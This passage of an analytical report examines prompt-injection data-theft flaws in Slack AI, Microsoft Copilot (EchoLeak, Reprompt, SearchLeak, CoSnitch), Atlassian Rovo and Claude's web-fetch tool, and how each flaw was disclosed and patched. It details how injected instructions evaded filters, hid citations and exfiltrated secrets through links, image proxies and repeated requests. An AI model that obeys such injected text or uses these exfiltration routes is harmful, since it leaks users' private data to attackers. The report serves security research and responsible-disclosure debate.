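The attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace. A co-worker would have one, as SC Media pointed out, and so would an outsider who had taken over a co-worker's account. PromptArmor noted that companies including Disney and Uber had already suffered leaks through Slack, so a malicious insider isn't far-fetched.

The victim also had to ask a question that brought up both messages and then click the link. Requiring a click would lower the flaw's severity on Microsoft's scale, but it isn't much protection when the link appears in an answer from the employer's own software, just when the user wants the key.

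PromptArmor says that the model was highly likely to follow an injected instruction, but it gives no success rate or number of attempts. Its screenshots show that the attack worked at least once. PromptArmor opens by claiming that attackers could steal "anything a user puts in a private Slack channel", but its test stole only one key, which the attacker's message named. It suggests that an attacker might not need to name the secret, because the same search also returned other messages about API keys.

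Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, likewise treated the key as just an example. He thought the bigger risk was that attackers had many chances to plant instructions that could draw out all kinds of private details. This is plausible, since none of the five steps requires the secret to be a key, but PromptArmor didn't demonstrate it.

On 14 August, Slack AI began to use uploaded files and connected drives, such as Google Drive, in its answers. PromptArmor's largest inference was that an attacker could hide an instruction in white text in a PDF and wait for an employee to download the file and upload it to Slack. The attacker would then not need an account in the workspace, which was the most restrictive condition of the original attack.

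PromptArmor had finished testing before the change. It said it had not tested an attack through files but considered it "highly likely" to work. That was a reasonable guess, because hidden text in documents had worked against other AI products. But Slack might have handled files differently from messages, and nobody outside the company had checked. SC Media reported that the file attack was untested and asked Salesforce about it, but got no answer. ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* repeated the PDF scenario without mentioning that PromptArmor hadn't tried it.

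### From report to patch

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 August | PromptArmor reports the flaw to Slack. Slack AI starts using files on the same day. |
| Thursday 15 August | Slack asks for more information. PromptArmor sends more videos and screenshots, and says that it intends to publish. |
| Friday 16 August | Slack asks another question, and PromptArmor answers it. |
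| Monday 19 August | Slack rejects the report, calling the evidence insufficient. |
| Tuesday 20 August | PromptArmor publishes the attack. Slack deploys a patch. |
| Wednesday 21 August | Slack publishes a statement. |

The account of the private exchange comes from PromptArmor, and the patch date comes from Slack's statement (2024). SC Media dates the patch to Wednesday, possibly because Slack announced it that day. If Slack's date is right, the flaw stayed open for less than a day after publication.

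Slack said in its statement that it investigated when it "became aware of the report". The statement mentions the blog post of 20 August but doesn't name PromptArmor or mention the private report, the questions or the rejection. Slack didn't directly confirm to SC Media that it had patched the flaw PromptArmor reported, although the dates and the description leave little doubt that it had. PromptArmor praised Slack's security team for its quick responses and attributed the misunderstanding to how new prompt injection was.

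### Slack's reason for rejecting the report

Slack rejected the report, saying that the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, as the reference in Slack AI's answer showed. All members of a workspace can search public channels, including those they haven't joined, which Slack called "intended behavior".

Slack may have described the first video correctly. In the key theft that PromptArmor published, the citation pointed to the private channel, but in the phishing demonstration it pointed to the attacker's public channel. The video may therefore have shown the phishing attack, or another run in which no private data visibly leaked. The attack is also easy to misunderstand. Willison, who knows the subject well, called it "a little hard to follow", and PromptArmor later added a clarification near the top of its post.

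Even so, Slack's reply did not address PromptArmor's complaint, which was that a private key could leave the workspace. The public channel was only how the attacker's instruction got in. Ordinary Slack search would have listed the key and the attacker's message as separate results, and the message would have had no effect. Slack AI combined the two into a link that sent the key to the attacker.

Slack AI's design rule helps explain the mistake. According to Slack's *How We Built Slack AI To Be Secure and Private*, the assistant uses only data that the person asking can already see, and only that person sees the answer. The attack did not break this rule, because the victim was allowed to read both the key and the public message, and nobody else saw the answer.

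But the rule limits only who can read the text that goes into the model. Another member can still write some of that text, and the answer can still contain a link to an outside website. Slack AI therefore met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. In its reply, Slack defended searching public messages but didn't address the links that could send data out.

Willison concluded on the day of publication that Slack did not yet understand "the nature and severity of this problem". That seems fair, although he was relying on the part of Slack's reply that PromptArmor quoted.

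Slack has since added protections to both the model's input and its output. In 2026, Slack's security page for its AI features still explained privacy in terms of what each member may read, but it also listed "guardrails". Slack's guide to these includes a filter on web addresses to prevent phishing and changes to how Slack assembles the model's input to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Slack's 2024 statement doesn't describe the patch, so it isn't clear whether either measure dates from then.

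### Slack's wording

In its statement of 21 August, Slack said it had "no evidence at this time of unauthorized access to customer data". A spokesperson told ITPro that, on the information then available, the company had "no indication that unauthorized access to customer data occurred", and promised to notify affected parties "without undue delay" if Slack learned of any.

In 2024 Slack said only that it had found no sign of unauthorised access. How much that shows depends on which records it could search, and Slack's engineers had written that the company didn't store search answers on disk. Slack had made a stronger claim in 2017, after a researcher found a different bug that could have exposed private chats. Fortune (2017) reports that Slack fixed that bug in about five hours and said it had investigated thoroughly "to confirm that this had never been exploited". Neither Slack nor PromptArmor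 reported a victim in the 2024 case, but the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards still lists it, under the title *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024).

Slack also described the flaw as a way to "phish users for certain data" under "very limited and specific circumstances". The circumstances were limited, since the attacker needed an account and the victim had to click a link. But "phish" describes the theft of the key poorly. In ordinary phishing, the victim types a secret into a fake page. Here, Slack AI had already put the secret in the link, so the victim didn't knowingly hand over anything.

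The word used to describe a flaw can affect how serious it sounds. The 2026 version of Slack's bug bounty policy lists deceptive content that could lead to phishing as an example of a medium-severity flaw, and unauthorised access to sensitive data under high severity.

### Publishing after six days

PromptArmor published six days after its first report, much sooner than CERT/CC's 45-day deadline or Project Zero's 90-day one. It argued that customers needed to know so they could change their settings. After Slack rejected the report, there was also no fix to wait for, and Project Zero would have published at that point too. If PromptArmor had stayed quiet, customers would have remained exposed and unwarned until Slack changed its mind or someone attacked them.

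PromptArmor advised administrators to restrict Slack AI's access to files, but this would have helped less than its post implies. Slack's help page lists three settings, and even the strictest, which excludes all files, leaves messages in the search. Excluding files would have blocked the untested PDF attack but not the message attack that PromptArmor had tested.

Administrators would have had to turn off Slack AI to block both, using a switch that Slack's help pages had already described in May 2024. That meant giving up a feature their company was paying for, and they had no reason to do so until someone told them about the flaw. The argument for warning them therefore holds, although this remedy was more drastic than the one PromptArmor recommended.

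The case against publishing is that the flaw was still open. The post included the full text of the attacker's instruction, which a disgruntled employee at any company with Slack AI could have adapted in minutes. Some administrators would not have seen the warning for days.

PromptArmor could also have tried harder to change Slack's mind. On 15 August, four days before the rejection, it announced that it intended to publish, so the rejection can't have been its only reason. Its timeline shows no reply to Slack after 19 August, although Slack's mistake was specific enough that one more message might have cleared it up. PromptArmor also had a commercial interest in publicity, because it sells a service that monitors the AI in other companies' products, which it advertises below the post. Neither that interest nor the way it handled the disclosure makes its finding wrong.

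Slack's current bounty rules would not have allowed publication on this timetable. They give Slack up to 30 days to consider a report and forbid finders to publish elsewhere without its approval, whatever the report's status. A finder whose report Slack had wrongly rejected would therefore still need its permission to warn its customers. PromptArmor doesn't say whether it used the bounty programme, and the rules may have been different in 2024.

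Slack declined to act on Monday and deployed a patch on Tuesday, so publication very probably caused the patch, which favours PromptArmor's decision to publish. But PromptArmor couldn't have known that Slack would move so fast. If the patch had taken a month, potential attackers would have had working instructions for that whole month.

PromptArmor might have done better to publish a warning immediately, advise customers to turn Slack AI off, and hold back the exact instruction for a week or two. Schneier's argument for publishing details is weaker here, because Slack already had the details and dismissed the report anyway. Public attention may have mattered more than the instruction. But a vaguer post would have been harder for outsiders to assess. On the day of publication, Willison could explain to his readers how the attack worked and what was wrong with Slack's reply, because PromptArmor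 had published both.

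## EchoLeak, 2025: a report kept private until the fix

In January 2025, five months after the Slack case, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that a stranger's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. Copilot is Microsoft's assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. The researchers kept the flaw secret until Microsoft had fixed it, and on 11 June they published the attack under the name EchoLeak.

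### How the email got its data out

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim's team spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. Copilot had several defences against this kind of attack, and Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives Aim's account of how the attack got past each one.

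The first was a filter that tries to spot injected instructions before they reach the model. Aim worded its email as instructions to the employee receiving it and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Office workers get instructions by email all day, so the message looked normal and the filter let it through.

The email then had to get from the mailbox into the model's input. When an employee asks Copilot how parental leave works, for example, Copilot searches her mail, files and chats for passages close in meaning to her question. An email about a single subject would match few questions, so Aim wrote a long one with sections on many routine subjects, such as leave and onboarding, and repeated its instructions in each. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often.

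The instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its input and add it to a web address. Besides Maria's question, that input could include her earlier conversation with Copilot and any documents the search had found. The possible loss therefore depended partly on what she had been doing. For example, an attack just after she had discussed a salary spreadsheet could expose more than one in a new chat about leave.

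Copilot's second defence removed links to outside websites from its answers. It caught links written the usual way in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, but missed a less common form that puts the address on a separate line. That gap alone would have let an attacker steal the data if Maria clicked the link.

Aim wanted an attack that needed no click. The same gap let the model include a picture, which a browser fetches automatically. But Copilot's web page had a third defence, a list of the sites from which the browser could load pictures, and the attacker's site wasn't on it.

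The researchers therefore looked for a permitted site that would pass the request on. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation. Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings program, had a service that required no such step. It fetches outside content to make link previews, so the browser could request the picture through Teams, which would then fetch it from the attacker's server. The picture's address contained the secret, which ended up in the server's log.

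Copilot also normally cites its sources. In its email, Aim asked the reader never to mention the message, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed the instruction. Maria would probably have seen at most a broken image.

The gap in link removal and the overly permissive Teams service were fairly conventional web-security mistakes that programmers could fix, and fixing either one would have stopped this version of the attack. The weakness in the first filter is harder to remove because the filter has to distinguish malicious requests from the ordinary ones in an inbox.

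### What "zero-click" means

Aim called EchoLeak a *zero-click* vulnerability. Maria doesn't have to click a link or even open the email. But she does have to ask Copilot a question that brings the email into its input, as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains. In Aim's video, the victim asks about a subject mentioned in the attacker's email, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

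Some accounts left out the user's question to Copilot. Goldman's article explains that Copilot scans a user's emails "in the background", which suggests that the email only had to arrive. United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* claims that EchoLeak "obliterates" the need for user interaction. The phrase "without (almost) any user interaction", in TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, is more accurate.

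The attack works only if a user's question leads Copilot to retrieve the email, but this offers little protection to someone who uses Copilot all day. If each question independently had a 1% chance of retrieving the email, an employee who asked ten questions a day would have about a 63% chance of setting off the attack within ten working days (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Ravia's claim that the attack needs no *specific* behaviour is reasonable, because many ordinary questions could trigger it.

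EchoLeak depended on the employee using Copilot, so an employee who had Copilot but never used it would have been safe from this attack, and an attacker couldn't choose when the theft happened. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, compared EchoLeak to zero-click attacks on mobile phones, which can succeed as soon as a message arrives. That comparison slightly overstates how automatic EchoLeak was.

### Aim's name for the flaw

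Ravia proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a large language model (LLM) use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an email from outside the company referred to information from inside it. Ravia considered this the clearest warning sign in the attack.

He agreed that EchoLeak was best classified as indirect prompt injection, but thought defenders needed narrower categories. He gave the example of buffer overflows, software flaws in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. Identifying one type, the stack overflow, helped programmers develop a specific defence, in which they place a known value next to the vulnerable memory and stop the program if that value changes.

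Willison (2025) didn't think the pattern was new or needed a name. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, a commentary that takes its title from Aim's report, he said he had seen similar attacks on "a dozen different products", and he blamed this one on the same mixing of instructions and data.

The new term, "scope violation", identifies a narrower group of attacks. It would cover the Slack AI key theft, but not a hidden instruction that only made an assistant give an accountant the wrong bank details, because that needn't involve any private data. The term could also help filter designers. Aim's email didn't look like an instruction to an AI, but it contained a request for information from outside the email, and a filter could check for such requests.

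Legitimate emails can also require the assistant to combine an outside message with an internal document. A customer might write, "Please check our contract and tell me when it renews," and handling such requests is a large part of what people want from an office assistant. A program can protect its memory by checking whether a known value has changed, but a language model has no equally clear sign that a request has gone too far.

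The term therefore usefully describes one kind of indirect prompt injection, but it does not identify a separate type of flaw or provide a defence as dependable as the one in Ravia's analogy. Aim also had a commercial reason to promote the term, since it advertises its own protection against scope violations in the report.

### From the first repair to the public record

Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft first tried to repair Copilot in April but found more security problems around the flaw in May. Microsoft finished the repair that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Gruss said that five months was "on the (very) high side" for such a flaw. He seems to have counted up to publication, because the repair took about four months. Part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining an unfamiliar problem to them.

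On 11 June, Microsoft published an advisory and the identifier CVE-2025-32711. It had fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains Microsoft's decision that year to issue identifiers for flaws in its cloud services even when customers have no patch to install.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the inputs to both scores.

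| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Base score | 9.3, "critical" | 7.5, "high" |
| Ease of attack | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| User interaction needed | None | None |
| Damage | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Harm to secrecy of data | High | High |
| Harm to accuracy of data | Low | None |
| Harm beyond the flawed component | Yes | No |

NVD and Microsoft agreed on how easy the attack was and how badly it could expose data. NVD gave the same answers as in the earlier example, which scored 7.5. Microsoft also decided that the harm reached beyond the flawed component, which alone would raise the score to 8.6, and that there was a low level of harm to accuracy, which brought it to 9.3.

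The entry doesn't explain these choices, but both sets are defensible. An attack on Copilot could expose mail and files held in other Microsoft services, which supports Microsoft's answer on wider harm. The attacker also controlled part of Copilot's reply, which could count as damage to accuracy. NVD may have treated Copilot and the data it reads as a single system, and the theft as only a loss of secrecy.

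Most readers saw only the higher score. CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which tracks changes to the record, shows that NVD added its lower score on 10 July, a month after the news coverage.

Neither Microsoft nor NVD counted Maria's question as user interaction. If they had, Microsoft's score would have fallen to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5, and neither would have rated the flaw critical. The usual argument for not counting the question is that Maria would have asked it anyway, whereas an attacker has to persuade someone to click a link.

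### What Microsoft said about attacks

In the advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft answered "No" to whether anyone had exploited the flaw. A spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting it "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". Both statements are firmer than Slack's "no evidence" in 2024.

Later accounts reported this with varying certainty. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) said there was no evidence of malicious use, without attributing the claim to Microsoft in that sentence. The summary of Ravia's report says Aim was "not aware" of any affected customers, while its closing questions and answers say Microsoft had "confirmed" there were none.

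These accounts don't amount to several independent investigations. Aim could speak about its own tests and what it had heard, but Microsoft ran the service, so it was in a much better position to look for attacks across its customers. Neither the advisory nor the spokesperson's statement describes how Microsoft searched for them.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation for EchoLeak, while the security company Kaspersky (2025) lists the same flaw with the words "Public exploits exist for this vulnerability". The two entries don't conflict about whether there were victims, because Kaspersky's refers only to the availability of an attack method. The GCVE page describes a published proof of concept as "a public exploit, not exploitation".

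The GCVE page also includes an automatic forecast called EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, it gave EchoLeak a 7.2% chance, higher than for about 94% of listed flaws. Microsoft had repaired the only affected service 18 months earlier, so the figure doesn't measure the current danger to Copilot users.

### A real product and a real victim

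Reddy and Gujral (2025) wrote an academic case study of the flaw, *EchoLeak: The First Real-World Zero-Click Prompt Injection Exploit in a Production LLM System*. They relied on public material and didn't repeat the attack, so their paper is useful as an analysis but isn't a second test of Aim's claims.

"Real-world" in the subtitle could refer to the product or to the victim. Copilot was a real product, with more than 10,000 business customers by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral. "Production" similarly means a system in actual use rather than one built for an experiment. Aim's attack got past defences that Microsoft had deployed, so it is stronger evidence than an attack on a laboratory model would have been.

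No public account identifies a real victim. Aim demonstrated the attack on the actual product, not a test replica, but targeted only itself. The word "exploit" adds to the confusion because it can mean either a method of attack or the use of that method against somebody. "Real-world exploit" is a fair description of Aim's work in the first sense, but readers who take it in the second will wrongly think a crime was committed.

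Reddy and Gujral's paper can be read as describing either a real breach or a demonstration. They call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. They also write that earlier attacks had produced no confirmed real-world breaches, which suggests that EchoLeak had. Yet they describe the private report and repair as "a coordinated disclosure that prevented harm". These passages are consistent only if the exfiltration happened in Aim's demonstration.

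The word "first" also needs qualification, because Willison's dozen earlier products show that EchoLeak wasn't the first demonstration of data theft by prompt injection in a real product. Reddy and Gujral themselves cite a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues whose title already referred to compromising "real-world" applications. Ravia's more careful claim is that earlier attacks either required the user to point the assistant at a malicious source or severely limited what the attacker could steal, and that EchoLeak had neither limitation. He is less careful in the version of his report now on the website of Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025. That version calls EchoLeak the "first practical attack" of its kind, while the passage that SecurityWeek quoted in June 2025 called it a "novel practical attack".

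At least one later paper, *The Chronos Vulnerability* (Narayan, Singh and Baskar, 2026), cited Reddy and Gujral and described EchoLeak as an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration from a production environment". Aim, Microsoft and the case study reported no such use. A month after that paper, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) called the same attack a "controlled research chain" and noted that Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers.

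News headlines can lead to the same mistake. In December 2026, the former Aim team published three more Copilot flaws. The headline of TechRadar's report on them, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), referred to a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but the article says the researchers found no evidence of real attacks.

### What five months of secrecy bought

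Aim kept its instructions for the attack private while they still worked, so attackers could not use them. Because Copilot is a hosted service, Microsoft could protect every customer at once by changing its own servers, and the attack no longer worked on anyone by the time Aim published it.

A standard deadline would have allowed publication before the flaw was fixed. CERT/CC's 45 days would have run out by mid-March at the latest, and Project Zero's 90 days between 1 April and 1 May. Microsoft was then still working on a repair that turned out to be incomplete. Publication in April would have given attackers a detailed guide to a service that still had weaknesses. A deadline might also have made Microsoft work faster, but perhaps not by much, since it repaired each of the three later Copilot flaws in less than four months, judging by the dates in Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*.

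Because the report was private, customers didn't know about the risk and couldn't decide whether Copilot was worth using while an outsider could steal data from it with an email. A law firm that knew might, for example, have withdrawn it from partners handling a confidential merger and left it with staff who mostly used it to draft newsletters.

Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Ensar Seker, an outside expert, told SC Media that organisations should defend against similar attacks by stopping assistants from reading external email. That would remove the attacker's way in, but it isn't clear that Copilot customers had such a setting before the fix. They could at least have stopped using Copilot, as Slack's customers could have switched off Slack AI. That would have been expensive and annoying, but by keeping the report private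 until the fix, Microsoft and Aim effectively made the choice for them.

The secrecy also affected people who had never used Copilot. Gruss thought other companies' assistants might have the same weakness, and Aim hoped its report would make those companies "wake up". For five months, they couldn't learn from the discovery. Aim could perhaps have warned them privately, but each extra recipient would have made a leak more likely.

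Even after publication, customers learned little about their past risk. In the advisory, as exploitDog reproduces it, Microsoft said it had fully dealt with the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything. The advisory didn't specify when Copilot had become vulnerable or list any signs of an attack. Ravia told readers that their organisation had "very likely" been at risk until recently. A company could have checked by searching its old mail for messages like Aim's, but only if it had kept that mail, and the search would have started at least five months after Microsoft learned of the problem.

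The embargo still looks like the better choice, at least until the fix in May. A public warning detailed enough to help customers would also have told attackers where to look, and many customers would probably have kept using Copilot anyway. This assumes that no attacker had already found the flaw. Rauch's worry about secrecy in 1999 was that attackers might already know about a flaw that was being kept private.

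## When to publish, and what a fix covers

Aim kept EchoLeak secret until Microsoft had fixed it, which in effect let Microsoft choose the publication date. A finder who sets a deadline keeps that choice, and the vendor knows the details will come out on that date whether or not the fix is ready.

### Deadlines for hosted services

Finders developed their deadlines for software that customers install, where publication can endanger people who are slow to install the patch. A hosted assistant doesn't have this problem, so the finder can safely publish on the day of the fix.

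Before the fix, though, publication is often worse for customers of a hosted service than for users of installed software. The administrator of an installed program can often disable one component, disconnect the machine from the internet or go back to a version without the flaw, but the customer of a hosted assistant has only the settings that the vendor provides. For Slack AI, the only setting that would have worked turned off the whole product, and Aim knew of none that would have stopped EchoLeak. If a deadline expires before such a flaw is fixed, attackers learn how to use it while many customers can do little to protect themselves.

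A disclosure deadline for a hosted service is useful mainly before it expires, because it gives the vendor a reason to finish the fix. This only works if the vendor believes the researcher will publish. Project Zero has published unfixed flaws before, so vendors have reason to take its deadlines seriously. A lone researcher hoping for a bounty is less convincing, especially if the bounty rules forbid publication without the vendor's consent.

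Project Zero shortened its deadlines in November 2026 because people can work out a flaw from its patch and because someone else may find the same bug. Working out the flaw is much harder with a hosted AI assistant, because the vendor never hands out the repaired code. But the risk that someone else will find it is at least as serious, since anyone with an account can start testing the assistant by typing.

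### Three Copilot flaws in 2026

The data security company Varonis published flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products in January, June and August 2026. All three attacks began with a link to a real Microsoft address that contained a prompt. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot ran the prompt as if the victim had typed it. In EchoLeak, the instructions arrived by email and had no effect until the victim asked a question.

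The first flaw, described in Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Copilot had a safeguard against putting private data into a web address it was about to fetch. The safeguard covered only the first request, so Varonis told Copilot to do everything twice. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase on the first attempt and sent it on the second. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, so nobody could tell from the link alone what the attacker would steal.

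Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it 135 days later, on 13 January 2026, according to Red Hot Cyber. When it published, Varonis reassured enterprise customers that the flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Five months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack on the enterprise product's search page that began with the same link technique. The researchers were surprised that it worked there, given the extra safeguards expected of enterprise products. They needed two more flaws to get the data out. The first was that Copilot turned pictures in its answers into harmless plain text only after it had finished writing, when the browser had already requested them. The second was that the sites from which the browser was allowed to load pictures included Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which has an image-search feature that fetches pictures from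 other websites. Bing therefore requested the attacker's picture from an address that contained the stolen data.

The January reassurance may well have been correct about the attack Varonis tested. But a customer could easily have taken it to mean that the enterprise product didn't have the same weakness.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) returned to Copilot Personal. This time, an ordinary link with a prompt only filled in the text box, and the victim still had to press Enter. Adding an undocumented setting to the link made the prompt run by itself. The researchers learned about the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt couldn't run automatically. Copilot refused but gave technical explanations, one of which named the setting and the protections that supposedly disabled it. Chatbots can invent such details, but these were accurate enough to build a working attack.

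| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Copilot Personal |
| Reported to Microsoft | 31 August 2025 | Varonis gives no date | December 2025 |
| Fixed | 13 January 2026 | By 15 June 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| Way in | Link containing a prompt | Link containing a prompt | Link containing a prompt and an undocumented setting |
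| Way out | Copilot fetched a web address | The browser requested a picture through Bing | Copilot fetched a web address |
| Identifier | None when published | CVE-2026-42824 | CVE-2026-24301 |

iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* reported that Reprompt had no CVE identifier. Microsoft did assign one to CoSnitch, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Anyone counting these flaws from the CVE list could therefore miss the first one.

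Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft had finished fixing Reprompt, so the dates don't support the idea that Varonis found CoSnitch by getting around a completed Reprompt fix. Microsoft had both reports for at least two weeks, then took another seven months to fix CoSnitch. Varonis doesn't explain the delay. The CoSnitch report covered three vulnerabilities, including one in how Copilot saves memories, and some may have been difficult to fix. Still, a 90-day deadline would have expired in March.

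Varonis also published the link technique in January while it knew of another, unfixed way to use links against the same product. It says it has seen no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch. Still, waiting for a fix to one flaw doesn't necessarily make publication safe, because the description may help attackers find another.

### Closing one route

An attack of this kind has to get its instructions in, avoid the safeguards and get the data out. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) calls these steps "Enter, Evade, Escape". Blocking any one step stops that particular attack, but the model still can't reliably tell instructions from data, so an attacker can look for another route.

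Attacks often send stolen data out by similar routes. EchoLeak used Teams to reach the attacker's server, and SearchLeak used Bing. Both are Microsoft services that the browser had permission to contact, and both fetched outside content on request, but repairing Teams did not close the route through Bing.

Willison (2026) collects comparable cases from other companies. The email program Superhuman allowed images from Google's document site, where an attacker could set up a form to record the stolen data. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that handles files, could contact Anthropic's own servers, and PromptArmor used that access to make it upload a victim's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. An agent from Salesforce, Slack's owner, still trusted an expired web domain, which researchers registered themselves. Each product restricted where data could go but had approved an address that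 an attacker could use.

In 2026, the team that discovered EchoLeak found three more ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes the attacks, which again began with an email and sent data out through an image's URL, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, at least 16 months after it fixed EchoLeak.

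Willison argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of his three conditions for data theft, and that outside communication is generally the easiest to remove. He doesn't think it's enough to make attacks less likely to work, because an attacker will keep trying until one succeeds. His remedy is sound, but it has to cover more than the assistant's own internet access. Varonis points out that in the SearchLeak attack the assistant couldn't reach the internet, and the data left through the browser.

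Anthropic fixed one data leak by removing an ability from web_fetch, Claude's tool for reading web pages. The tool could open only addresses that the user had entered or that appeared in search results or pages it had already read, so an attacker couldn't simply tell Claude to add a secret to the end of an address. The researcher Ayush Paul got around this by building a website with a separate link for each letter, which let Claude spell out the secret by following links. Willison reports that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

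That repair doesn't depend on recognising a malicious instruction, so an attacker can't defeat it by rewording the page. But it makes the tool less useful, because following links is a normal part of research. Vendors are therefore reluctant to make many such repairs.

A fix can also leave behind the results of earlier attacks. In CoSnitch, a malicious web page could make Copilot save the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory. The instructions would stay there until the user deleted them, even after a password change. Preventing new entries wouldn't remove old ones, and Varonis doesn't mention a clean-up by Microsoft. Someone whose assistant saved such an instruction in May might still have had it after the patch in August. Users need to know what to look for, which is a good reason to publish even when the vendor has fixed everything on its own servers.

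### The Rovo report

Rovo is Atlassian's assistant. Many companies keep their task lists and internal documents in Atlassian's products Jira and Confluence. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a file containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo collects the tickets and related documents, adds their contents to an attacker's web address and opens that address. The user sees a list of suggested changes to the tickets and no sign of the theft.

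Organisations can turn off web search in Rovo, but PromptArmor found that the attack still worked with it off, because the setting didn't remove Rovo's separate tool for opening web addresses.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Two days later, Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and assigned a case number. PromptArmor wrote again on 4 June and 29 July but says it heard nothing more. It published on 5 August, 74 days after its first report, which was after CERT/CC's deadline but before Project Zero's.

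In PromptArmor's account, Atlassian responded only with thanks and a case number. It may have been working on a repair without saying so. Atlassian did handle a report that summer of another Rovo flaw, which Varonis called RovoBlast. That flaw also involved a link containing a prompt, and Varonis reported it through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes. The Hacker News (2026) found that Atlassian had fixed the flaw on 8 July, the finder had confirmed the fix, and the report had earned $6,000. PromptArmor doesn't say which channel it used, so its report may have reached different people.

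PromptArmor described Rovo as still vulnerable on 5 August, four weeks after Atlassian repaired the link flaw. If that is right, the repair left another way to make Rovo send data out. Neither finder says whether the July repair was supposed to cover both flaws.

On 8 August, The Hacker News found no update to PromptArmor's report and could not confirm a later fix. According to PromptArmor, the flaw was open on 5 August, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it is still open. Neither Rovo flaw had a CVE identifier on 8 August. Because that includes the flaw Atlassian had fixed and paid for, the lack of an identifier is weak evidence against PromptArmor's report.

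PromptArmor's warning was useful because some administrators probably thought that turning off web search protected them. According to The Hacker News, organisations could instead block Rovo in particular products, and some enterprise customers could restrict it to certain groups of staff. Blocking it in one Jira product left chat and search available if another Jira product on the same site still had Rovo enabled. Even so, Rovo customers could do more than Copilot customers could have done about EchoLeak.

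After 74 days with almost no reply, PromptArmor had a fairly good case for publishing. The case would be stronger if PromptArmor had given Atlassian a publication date in advance, but its timeline doesn't show whether it did.

### Flaws that affect several vendors

The trick of putting a prompt in a link was known before Reprompt. Varonis notes that the security company Tenable had described it in ChatGPT and another company, LayerX, in Perplexity. Once Varonis published the Copilot version, anyone could try similar links on other assistants. Rovo remained vulnerable to one for nearly six more months. Varonis doesn't say when it found the Rovo flaw, so it may not have known about it in January.

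Suppose Dana finds a new attack that works on five companies' assistants. She has to tell all five, and if one repairs its product and publishes early, attackers can use the description against the other four. The companies therefore need to agree on a date, and the slowest one largely determines it. If each has a 90% chance of being ready within 90 days, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five will be ready is only 59% (0.9⁵). If any company is late, Dana has to keep waiting or expose that company's customers.

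For ordinary software, a clearinghouse such as CERT/CC can contact the vendors and help them agree on a publication date. That would help Dana, who may not know anyone at the five companies. But prompt injection can affect almost any assistant that reads outside text, so an embargo that included every vendor that might be affected could have hundreds of members, and a single leak would end it. Keeping a specific route into a specific product secret makes more sense than hiding the general method, which has been public for years.

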